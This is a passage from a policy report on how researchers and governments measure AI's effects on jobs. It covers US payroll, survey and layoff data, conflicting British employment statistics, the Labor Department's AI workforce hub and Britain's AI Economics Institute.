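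Employment grew faster in more exposed occupations. Each extra point on the scale went with 6.3% more employment growth for men and 0.2% for women. At the top of the scale, men's employment rose 17.8% and women's rose 0.5%. At the bottom, men's fell 4.9% and women's barely changed. Pew warns that other changes between the two periods may also have affected employment. The pandemic and the hiring boom that followed both fell between them. The figures for the second period are also averages over several years, so growth in 2023 could hide a decline in 2026.

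An occupation can also have a high exposure score while most of its employers have not yet bought any AI software.

### Asking businesses whether they use AI

Business surveys are meant to fill that gap. In the United States, the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey regularly measures how many firms have adopted AI, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025).

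Many of the survey questions are crude. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, found that federal surveys often ask firms only for a yes or no, ask inconsistently, and do not link the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. A company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same "yes" as a call centre that uses AI to handle half its calls. The paper concluded that existing federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

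In the spring of 2026, nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the statistical agencies to ask for better data on AI's effects on jobs, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). They were following up on a directive that Congress had attached to the 2026 budget, which told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track job loss, creation and displacement from AI.

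Better questions and linked records would allow a direct comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, so users and non-users might have hired differently even without it. A growing company may buy AI because it has money to spend, and a struggling one may buy it because it has already decided to cut staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) calls the method promising but lists this problem among several. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, and a firm that uses AI well may take customers, and therefore jobs, from one that doesn't.

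### Payroll records and young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used anonymous monthly payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. The exposure ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which had rated how far a language model could do each task in an occupation.

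Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The researchers therefore found no sign of widespread job losses.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They have 89, which is 19% fewer. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

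Payroll records include when each person joins and leaves a firm, so they can also show how the gap arose. Most of it came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little came from firms letting more of them go. Base pay hardly changed.

The study has weak points, and the researchers discuss them openly:

- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
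- The gap shrinks when the researchers compare only occupations with similar levels of education. Graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be especially good at what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.
- The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample has too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations to represent the country.
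- About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other records.

The researchers can answer some of these objections. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, and they later fell below it. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms. It also appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. This is the strongest evidence that AI is a cause, because there is no obvious reason why high interest rates would hurt young people in one set of occupations and not the other. The researchers still describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

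Fortune (2026) reports that when researchers first separated men and women, they found weaker employment growth among young women than young men, partly because more young women work in occupations exposed to AI. Pew's figures, which cover all ages, also show slower growth for women in exposed jobs.

### Following people who lost their jobs

Payroll records don't show what happens to most people after they leave a firm. Every two years, the US government adds questions to its monthly household survey for people who have recently lost a job in a layoff or closure. Statisticians call them "displaced workers", whatever the reason they lost the job. The questions cover the person's previous job, how long it took to find a new one and what the new job pays, but they don't cover AI.

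Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, worked around the missing question in a note of 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes the method. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the bank, took more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. He gave each of them a score that combined three things:

1. how exposed the person's occupation was to AI
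2. how widely the person's industry had adopted AI
3. whether the employer had abolished the position

Mei then treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. Those who had lost their jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be without a job a year later. In this group, workers aged 35 or over took about five weeks longer than other laid-off workers to return to full-time work, and younger workers took about three weeks longer.

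Among people laid off before 2023, Mei found no significant difference between the high scorers and the rest. If the score only picked out people who always struggle to find work, the difference would have appeared then too. But this comparison cannot rule out other causes that have hurt office workers since 2023, such as a general slump in white-collar hiring.

Like the Council of Economic Advisers' top quarter, the 30% was chosen rather than measured, and it doesn't mean that 30% of these people lost their jobs because of AI. The one-year figure also needs some caution, because the latest survey recorded people's situation in January 2026. By then, people laid off in 2025 had been looking for work for about a year at most, and many for much less.

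Mei said the effects were similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. Goldman had studied those waves separately. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that the damage to displaced workers could last for years, though recent graduates may be the best equipped to recover.

The official results of the same survey show that losing a job has become more costly in general. Among people who had lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 and had found full-time work again, about 49% earned as much as before or more, down from about 62% in the previous survey. These figures don't distinguish the effects of AI from those of a weak job market.

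### What employers say about their layoffs

Officials could ask employers why they cut jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, has counted job-cut announcements that mention AI since 2023. *It's Not All Doom and Gloom* (The Western Journal, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the number had reached 142,393 by the end of November, compared with 54,694 a year earlier.

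Challenger's count of job cuts relies on the reasons employers give. An employer may blame new technology for cuts caused by falling sales, because technology sounds like progress, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Announced cuts are also plans, which a company can later change. Most job losses are never announced this way. Challenger's total for the first eleven months of 2026 was about 680,000 cuts, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million displaced workers between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 2.5 million a year.

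New York State requires firms planning a large layoff to notify it under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025, the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers who tick it must name the technology.

In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to a state spokesperson cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among the companies that filed.

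The zero could mean that AI caused no mass layoffs in New York, but confusion about the checkbox is a likelier explanation. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state added the question without amending the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure whether chatbots count as "automation", or whether AI has to be the only cause. An honest employer could leave the box empty for any of these reasons. During much of the same period, employers across the country publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI.

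California has tried to ask employers a clearer question about AI and layoffs. From 2027, an employer there will have to state in a layoff notice when AI or other automation caused the cuts "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must give the number of jobs, the tasks the employer will automate and the type of technology. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January, while Giella gives July. The wording makes clear that employers must answer and that AI need not be the sole cause, but they will still judge for themselves what counts as "substantial".

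Neither form can record a job that an employer never filled. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 would require firms with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies, to estimate each year how many people they displaced, how many they hired and how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. The governor had not yet signed it in late July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The estimates would be the closest thing yet to a record of hiring that did not happen, but each would depend on a manager's opinion about whom the firm would otherwise have hired.

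California has also announced a public tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). Claims arrive quickly and cover the whole state. But a person generally needs a work history to claim benefits, so the tracker will miss most graduates who cannot find a first job, the group for whom the Stanford evidence is strongest.

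Layoff figures also leave out the jobs that AI creates. The Economist estimated in September that AI had created about 1 million American jobs since mid-2023, compared with about 200,000 layoffs that employers blamed on it. The Western Journal cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. The layoff figure is a tally of announcements, while the jobs figure is an estimate that attributes to AI any above-trend growth in occupations such as software development, as well as jobs building data centres.

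### Job adverts

Vacancy data come closer to showing hiring that never happened, because job adverts usually fall before hiring does. Fortune (2026) reports that US vacancies for office jobs are about 450,000 lower than in 2019, while vacancies for in-person work, such as health care and maintenance, are about 300,000 higher. Burning Glass found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but had hardly changed across the broader economy.

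Bank of England economists have found a similar pattern in Britain, where vacancies fell fastest in the occupations most vulnerable to AI. According to Sharma's *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost*, online adverts for customer service jobs have dropped by an average of 23% a year since 2023, a rate that would more than halve their number in three years.

Iscenko and Millet found that American job adverts did fall more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank. They argue that rising interest rates explain the timing better than AI does. This is a serious objection to studies that rely on vacancies, but it counts for less against the payroll results, in which the gap has kept growing through mid-2026.

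Job adverts are also becoming a less reliable sign of hiring. Generative AI makes them easy to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. If so, vacancy counts could understate the fall in hiring.

### What AI companies know

AI companies hold the most direct evidence of what people use AI for at work. Anthropic publishes some of it in its Economic Index, which matches a sample of users' requests to its Claude models with tasks in the Labor Department's occupational database. The index separates requests for Claude to do a task from requests for help with a task the user is still doing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this distinction when they found that young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where AI does the work.

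The index covers only one company's customers, who may not resemble all AI users, let alone all workers. The study's main results use the March 2025 version, which leaves out businesses that connect their own software to Claude, though later versions include them. Anthropic also chooses what to publish and how to classify it, so a government that wanted different figures would have to ask the company for them.

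A survey of AI users also misses some workers. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on about 9,700 active Claude users, roughly half of whom said they already hand at least 50% of their workload to AI. The heaviest users were the most optimistic about their careers. According to TRT Haber, experts object that the survey reaches only people who have managed to bring AI into their jobs and leaves out anyone AI has already replaced.

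### Forecasts

Scenario models start from assumptions about how much work AI will take over and how fast firms will adopt it, then calculate how many people would have to change jobs. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. Its model assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Many of those people would find other work, so the figure is not a forecast of unemployment.

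If the 15 million job losses were spread evenly over ten years, 1.5 million people would lose their jobs each year. About 2.5 million Americans a year already lose their jobs in layoffs and closures, so the increase would be large but not unprecedented. Goldman's economists expect the losses to be uneven because they think firms would automate faster in a recession, when other jobs are scarce.

The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending mainly on how quickly firms adopt automation, so it depends more on the assumed speed of adoption than on anything researchers have measured. Such models can help a government decide how much retraining it might have to pay for, but they are not evidence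 that displacement has begun.

### Why the findings can all be right

The main American studies disagree less than they seem to, because each covers different people and compares them with something different. Some find that occupations exposed to AI have grown, while others find 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Some find that young people have suffered most, while others find that older people take longer to find work.

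| Study | People or jobs covered | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Workers in 480 occupations | The same occupations in 2017–19 | More growth in exposed occupations, nearly all of it among men |
| Burning Glass Institute | All white-collar jobs | The 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million jobs missing |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 at ADP's client firms | People of the same age in less exposed jobs | 19% fewer workers than if employment had kept pace |
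| Goldman Sachs | People who lost jobs | Other people who lost jobs | About one month longer to find work |
| Challenger | Job cuts that employers announced | None | 142,393 blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026 |

An occupation can employ more people than it did in 2017–19 and still be well below its old trend, especially if it grew quickly after the pandemic and then shrank. Pew's result is therefore consistent with Burning Glass's.

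Young workers in exposed jobs are also too few to change national employment much. If they normally made up 3% of employees, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by about 0.6%, which growth elsewhere could easily hide. Yale University's Budget Lab found no relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment, according to Infobae, but a loss confined to one age group could well go undetected in a comparison of whole occupations.

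The studies' findings on age differ for a similar reason. Goldman's study covers only people who lost a job, so it leaves out graduates whom nobody hired. Experienced workers mostly keep their jobs, which is why the Stanford researchers find no gap among them, but those who do lose one may have skills that fit fewer of the remaining vacancies. If firms are adjusting mainly by hiring less, layoff announcements will miss most of the change.

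The findings are consistent with each other but don't prove that AI is their common cause. Higher interest rates could explain much of the white-collar shortfall and the early fall in vacancies. They don't easily explain why the gap is so much wider for young people, or why it is still widening. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody can yet say precisely by how much.

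### Half a million British employees

All of these comparisons assume that the government knows how many people are working, but Britain's two main sources disagree. The Labour Force Survey interviews a sample of households, while Real Time Information comes from the tax records that employers file when they pay their staff.

According to *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and van Reenen, 2026), the number of employees rose by 377,000 in the survey but fell by 133,000 in the tax records between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. The gap is 510,000 people, about 1.5% of the roughly 34 million people in work in Britain.

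The gap matters because economists look for AI's effects in productivity, which is output divided by the labour that produced it. If AI lets firms produce more with fewer people, productivity should rise. Du reports in *The boom in the denominator* that output rose by 2.1% over those six quarters. The table divides the same output by each count of workers, assuming nothing else about the workforce changed.

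| | Household survey | Tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Change in employees | +377,000 | −133,000 |
| As a share of 34 million people in work | +1.1% | −0.4% |
| Growth in output | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Growth in output per worker over six quarters | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| The same growth per year | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The choice of source therefore changes estimated productivity growth by about one percentage point a year. That is close to the whole effect some forecasters expect from AI. Goldman's assumed 15% gain, spread over ten years, comes to about 1.4% a year.

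The published gap in productivity growth is wider still. Barbas and colleagues put growth over the six quarters at 0.3% with the survey and 2.4% with the tax records, because their full measures of labour differ by more than the employee counts do. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), output per worker fell by 0.1% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 using the survey, but rose by 1.6% using tax records. In the year to the second quarter, the gap narrowed to one percentage point, with growth of 0.4% and 1.4%.

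The tax records are probably more accurate about employees, since nearly every employer has to file them, while the survey has struggled to get enough households to respond. The ONS began improving the survey in January 2024, so part of the rise in employment that the survey recorded may be workers whom interviewers had previously missed. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, calls the gap between the two sources in 2025 "implausible" as a real change in employment, and the ONS now recommends the estimates that draw on tax records.

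But tax records do not include the hours people work. To calculate output per hour, the ONS still has to take average hours from the survey, and the tax authority has dropped a plan to make employers report hours worked.

AI's role is unclear even in the better figures. Sharma reports that the study's economists think the change is probably an early sign of AI's effect on the economy. Du is more doubtful, because output has been growing more slowly than in the late 2010s and most of the improvement in productivity comes from weaker growth in labour. In April 2025 the government raised employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage, which made staff more expensive. In the year to July 2026, payroll employment in hotels and restaurants, where much of the work is physical, fell by 2.8%, compared with 0.3% across the economy.

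Du suggests that weaker firms may be closing and their staff moving to stronger ones, which would raise average productivity without any firm becoming more productive. National totals can't distinguish this from improvement inside firms, so Du proposes checking individual companies' records to see whether the survivors are producing more with the same staff.

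## What have the United States and Britain set up to study AI and jobs?

The United States and Britain have each created a unit to study AI's effects on employment. The American unit, the Labor Department's AI Workforce Research Hub, was due to open in January 2026, but there is no sign that it had done so by early December. In October 2026 the White House task force added its own workforce study. Britain launched the AI Economics Institute (AIEI) in June 2026 and later promised it another £23 million. Both units depend heavily on data that companies volunteer, and neither country has given its researchers a legal right to see information held by AI companies.

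### The AI Workforce Research Hub

The hub comes from Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Labor says the hub's tasks are recurring analysis, scenario planning and "actionable insights for workforce and education policy". Scenario planning here means working out what the country would need if AI's impact turned out small, moderate or severe.

The hub will use data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. This includes the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which tracks how many firms use AI. The Action Plan also told the department to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and to test new routes into entry-level work.

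The opening date of the Labor Department's AI workforce hub has slipped several times. Keith Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary and later acting secretary, promised a January 2026 launch in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025). In late April, Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said the hub would open in "the coming months" and become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work" (FedScoop, *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026). In July, FedScoop still called it "yet-to-be-launched" in *Labor Department eyes AI curriculum akin to China's teachings*. If it had not opened by early December, it was at least ten months late.

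The department has done some related work, none of which measures AI's effect on employment. In February 2026 it released an AI Literacy Framework, which the hub will include, according to GovCIO's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*. The same month it opened a data portal that combines 42 existing datasets, on subjects from unemployment claims to the price of childcare in each county. In April it agreed with the National Science Foundation to research how AI is changing labour markets and job requirements (Department of Labor, 2026).

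So far the department's officials have done most of the visible work, mainly by recruiting companies. Sonderling told senators in July that the BLS would eventually "take this over". The bureau had just asked for comments on adding questions about AI to its American Time Use Survey, in which a sample of people report how they spent the previous day. The answers could show how much of the working day people spend using AI. The sample would also include people who never use AI, whom a survey of one chatbot's customers would miss.

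### What 41 companies and organisations could contribute

Sonderling said the Labor Department went to companies because "the government does not have the data." He said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and usually neither can enforce it in court.

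The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners in July 2026. The table groups some of them by the kind of records they hold and lists what those records might add.

| Kind of partner | Examples | What their records could show |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and cloud companies | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Which tasks people give to AI, and which industries buy it |
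| Job sites and recruiters | Indeed, LinkedIn, Handshake, Randstad | Adverts, applications and hires, including for first jobs |
| Payroll and personnel software | Workday, UKG, Deel | Staff numbers, pay, and when people join and leave |
| Payment companies | Mastercard, Ramp | How much businesses spend on AI tools |
| Large employers | Walmart, PepsiCo, Tennessee Valley Authority | How one employer changed its staffing after adopting AI |
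| Labour-market researchers | Lightcast, Burning Glass Institute | Trends in the skills that employers ask for |

If the department could combine these records, it would have better evidence than any study published so far. It could use payment data to find out when a firm first bought AI, and payroll data to see what happened to the firm's hiring afterwards.

The list of partners left out some useful organisations, including ADP, whose payroll records gave Stanford's researchers their evidence about young workers, and Anthropic, which already publishes figures on how people use its models at work. It also included no trade union, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder" and said the department would continue to consult them.

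Companies that volunteer data may also differ from those that don't. *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, from the Conference Board, a research group whose members are businesses, warns that firms where AI's effects on workers are more sensitive may decline to share data. For example, a company that has replaced half its support staff with AI has some of the most useful records and a strong reason to keep them private. Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and personnel files.

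This problem is worst for the large employers, since each reports on its own decisions. It matters less for a job site or a payroll provider, whose records cover thousands of employers that had no say in whether to take part. The hub would therefore do better to rely on job sites and payroll providers and treat employers' own accounts as case studies. Even complete records would not settle whether AI caused a change in jobs, because firms often introduce AI during a wider reorganisation.

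Sonderling said the department would publish its findings. He also told Axios that he expected AI to assist workers more than replace them, and to create new jobs. In 2025 he wrote that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change rather than job loss. He may be right, but he runs the department that will decide what the hub publishes and when. The BLS releases its figures on a calendar it sets in advance, whether or not they suit the administration, so the results would be easier to trust if the BLS controlled the hub.

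Two of the hub's founding partners, the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker Nvidia, also ran a private task force on AI and the future of work. Its final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026 and proposed ways to support workers through disruption. Nvidia, whose sales depend on companies adopting AI, seems to have offered advice on displaced workers before the hub offered any evidence about them.

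*Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes why the delay matters. Some economists expect little change in employment soon. Others, along with several leading AI developers, warn that large effects could arrive within one to five years. If those warnings are right, a hub that opens a year late could miss much of the period it was meant to record. Researchers also need figures from before a change to measure it, and the department can't go back to survey workers in 2025 about how they used AI.

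### Kupor's workforce study

The White House task force assigned its own study of AI and the workforce to Scott Kupor, the vice chair who runs the federal personnel office. He is to work with the Labor Department.

Little is publicly known about how Kupor will do the workforce study. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* covers an October interview in which he discussed model safety and data centres' demand for power and water, but it mentions no plan for the study. The study has no separate public due date, but if it feeds into the task force's report to Trump, Kupor has to finish it by February 2027.

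That timetable is too short for a new survey. A survey needs a sample, tested questions and months of replies, and researchers can see AI's effect on hiring only by following the same firms for years. Kupor will probably have to combine existing studies, which appear to disagree, with whatever the Labor Department's partners have already provided.

His office does have an unusual resource, its personnel records on federal employees, which include occupation, age, pay and dates of joining and leaving. Kupor could use them to compare agencies that introduced AI early with those that did not. But the Trump administration has cut many federal jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make any jobs lost to AI very hard to identify. Government staff also have more protection against dismissal than most private employees, so the results would be weak evidence of AI's effects at a call centre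 or a software company.

### Fewer staff to count the jobs

Both American projects rely on ordinary employment statistics, and the agencies that produce them have been shrinking. On 22 July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched its state-level figures on job openings, hires and departures from monthly to annual release, according to its *State Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). Each annual release will include monthly estimates for the previous calendar year. If the next release also comes in July, state officials will not see their job openings for January 2026 until July 2027, 18 months later.

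The bureau still publishes national figures every month. But the best evidence of AI's effect so far is a fall in hiring, and a fall concentrated in a few states with many software or finance jobs may not show up in a national total. States are also trying different policies, such as California's and New York's rules on layoff notices, and comparing their results promptly requires state data.

The Census Bureau offered a partial substitute. Newsroom America reported that in September the bureau announced a webinar on using its Quarterly Workforce Indicators to follow state labour markets. The indicators cover hires and departures by state, industry and workers' age, so they could show a drop in hiring of people in their early twenties. They do not cover vacancies or occupations, so they cannot separate a bank's programmers from its cashiers.

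Staff cuts as well as tight funding have strained the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Its budgeted staff fell 12%, from 2,019 full-time posts in the 2025 budget year to 1,773 in 2026, according to its budget figures. Its funding rose 0.6%, from about $704 million to about $708.5 million, which inflation would more than cancel. Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a group of organisations and individuals that supports the agency, asked Congress for at least $754 million for 2027.

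Other statistical agencies have lost more staff. All 13 main federal statistical agencies have fewer staff than in January 2025. Six have lost at least a third of their staff and two have lost more than two-thirds, according to Data Rescue Project's *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies* (2026). In late July 2026, only six had permanent leaders. FEDmanager's *Federal Statistical Agencies Face Staffing Losses as Congress Weighs Hearing* (2026) links the losses to halted projects, low response rates and less data. Seven agencies had begun hiring again, but new recruits do not replace the lost experience.

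The administration has asked for further cuts at most of these agencies in 2027 and wants to move the BLS from the Labor Department to the Commerce Department, according to the American Statistical Association's *FY27 statistical agency budget developments* (2026). The move could help research on AI, because Commerce already houses the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Equitable Growth found that federal labour data are fragmented and hard to link, and a single department might more easily match a firm's answers about AI with its employees' records. But a reorganisation takes time from staff who are already stretched. It would also put the hub and the agency that is supposed to take it over in different departments.

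Trust in the figures has suffered too. In the summer of 2025 Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the bureau. Sonderling instead blames the loss of trust on a large downward revision after the 2024 election, which showed weaker job growth under Biden than first estimated. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner. He told senators the public needed to know that science rather than politics drove the agency's decisions.

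Sonderling rightly describes company data as a supplement to official statistics. If adverts on one job site fall by 10%, employers may be hiring less or may have moved to a rival site. A representative survey can show which, so private datasets become harder to interpret when the survey weakens. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh has also set up a task force to look for faster data, so two parts of government are now turning to private sources while official ones decline.

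### Britain's AI Economics Institute

The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched AIEI on 8 June 2026 as a joint research organisation. The Treasury controls spending and tax, so it would have to pay for any response to job losses. The science department contributed its Future of Work Unit, including the unit's research programme and links with trade unions and employers. AIEI's prospectus predates Burnham's reorganisation in July, which divided up the science department's work, so the Treasury's partner in AIEI has presumably changed.

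The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) calls the institute the first government-backed one of its kind in the world. Ministers copied the design of AISI, a specialist team inside government that mixes civil servants with outside experts. The new institute's chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. A director and a chief economist work under him.

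According to its prospectus, the AI Economics Institute (2026) will build and analyse evidence about the British economy and develop models and scenarios of how AI could affect it.

According to the prospectus, current estimates rest largely on exposure to AI. AIEI wants to know how much firms actually use AI and how deeply they have built it into their work. It plans to gather the relevant surveys and government records, find the gaps, and fill some of them with private data, including AI companies' figures on how customers use their models. It will then look for ways to link public and private sources.

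For example, an insurer might tell AIEI that it gave its claims staff an AI system in March. Tax records would show how many people the insurer employed each month before and after, and when each person joined or left. They do not include occupations, but LinkedIn profiles could suggest who worked in claims. An analyst could link these sources and compare the insurer with similar firms that had not bought the system, although firms that choose AI may differ in other ways.

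The government has so far promised only to "explore" what data the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) could make available. This caution is reasonable because the law protects taxpayers' confidentiality and a linked file would reveal a great deal about individuals. The prospectus promises a framework of legal, ethical and security standards for all the data AIEI holds.

AIEI also plans to produce regular indicators and dashboards for government departments, broken down by region, sector and demographic group, and to help the ONS measure what AI makes harder to count. For example, if an accountancy firm uses AI to give better advice at the same price, its customers gain but measured output may not change. Statisticians call correcting for this "quality adjustment". It is particularly difficult for services, which make up most of the British economy.

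As well as job numbers, AIEI will study how AI affects wages and the mix of tasks within a job, how the gains are divided between workers and the owners of capital, and under what conditions AI helps workers. It will also study trade, since Britain imports AI services and some of the money a firm saves by replacing staff with AI may go to a company abroad.

The prospectus says that existing models tend to rely on untested assumptions, and that their results can change greatly when the assumptions do. One such assumption is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with AI when AI becomes cheaper. In the standard model, if the cost of AI halves relative to wages, the amount of AI firms use per worker rises by about 41% with an elasticity of 0.5 and quadruples with an elasticity of 2.

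The effect on jobs depends just as much on how customers respond. Suppose AI lets each translator do twice as much work and the price of translation falls. If customers then buy twice as much translation, all the translators keep their jobs. If customers buy only 50% more, a quarter of the jobs disappear. Economists who agree about what AI can do can therefore still predict opposite effects on employment, so AIEI plans to test which assumptions drive the estimates and to revise them as evidence arrives.

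It will work on the scenarios with AISI, the Bank of England and the Government Office for Science, among others. AISI's involvement is valuable because its tests measure how quickly models' abilities improve, which economists usually have to guess. The scenarios will cover output, prices, employment and the public finances over short, medium and long periods, as well as different ways the economy could adjust. Two economies that adopt AI at the same speed could end up with very different unemployment rates if workers in one find it easier to move to a new occupation or town.

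AIEI is "not a policy-setting body". It can tell ministers that entry-level hiring has fallen and estimate why, but government departments decide whether to change taxes, training or benefits. This separation should help its economists report awkward results without appearing to campaign for a policy, but it also means that no minister has to respond to those results.

### Can it judge companies with their own data?

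On the day AIEI launched, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement with the government. They promised "close collaboration" and agreed to share insights about AI use in Britain, "including by building on data and analysis already published by labs". The government was to set up a working group with them by the end of June. More than 20 major companies, including BT, Accenture and the energy company EDF, also agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. LinkedIn's existing agreement with the Future of Work Unit passed to AIEI.

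The AI companies offered insights, which they can select and summarise before anyone in government sees them. The statement does not commit them to hand over unpublished records, answer particular questions or let AIEI check their calculations, so the phrase "data sharing" overstates what they promised.

They also have a stake in the results. Evidence that AI raises productivity helps them sell it, while evidence that it replaces workers could bring taxes or regulation. A company could shape the evidence without falsifying anything. For example, it could publish how many people use its model but stop publishing how often they give it a whole task, the figure most relevant to job displacement.

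AIEI has several safeguards against this:

- **Independent records of jobs.** Tax records and ONS surveys show who is employed, and AI companies have no control over them.
- **More than one supplier.** The government acknowledges that a single platform gives only a partial picture. With four AI companies, analysts can compare one company's figures with another's.
- **Outside scrutiny.** An advisory board will include people from universities, business and labour-market institutions, though the government had not named its members at the launch.
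- **Public money.** The government funds the institute and sets its research agenda.

The first of these is the most important. AIEI doesn't need the AI companies' help to establish what has happened to British employment. It needs them mainly to work out how much of a change AI caused, because that depends on knowing which firms and occupations use AI and for what. If the companies withheld their best data, AIEI could still report a fall in junior hiring, but it would be less certain of the cause.

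AIEI's publication policy is a weaker point. It will publish "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate", so officials can withhold a finding without outsiders knowing it existed. The policy protects confidential company data, and companies may not share any without that protection. The institute could partly make up for this secrecy by publishing a list of the data it requested but did not receive.

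Some researchers want a legal right of access instead. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, report on a Brussels workshop whose participants ranked the signals most worth watching:

- vacancies for junior jobs
- exposure to AI and adoption of it, by occupation
- changes in the structure of firms
- the labour share of GDP, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers

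They argue that AI companies should have to give researchers access to usage data, so that researchers can check what firms report about their own adoption of AI. They also want the European Union to create a counterpart to AIEI inside the European Commission's employment directorate, with live dashboards instead of infrequent reports.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits and runs job centres, was not one of AIEI's two founding departments. Its staff would be among the first to see a wave of displaced workers and would have to help them. The Treasury's involvement makes AIEI's findings more likely to influence the budget, but the Department for Work and Pensions needs them just as much.

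### The AI Taskforce and large job losses

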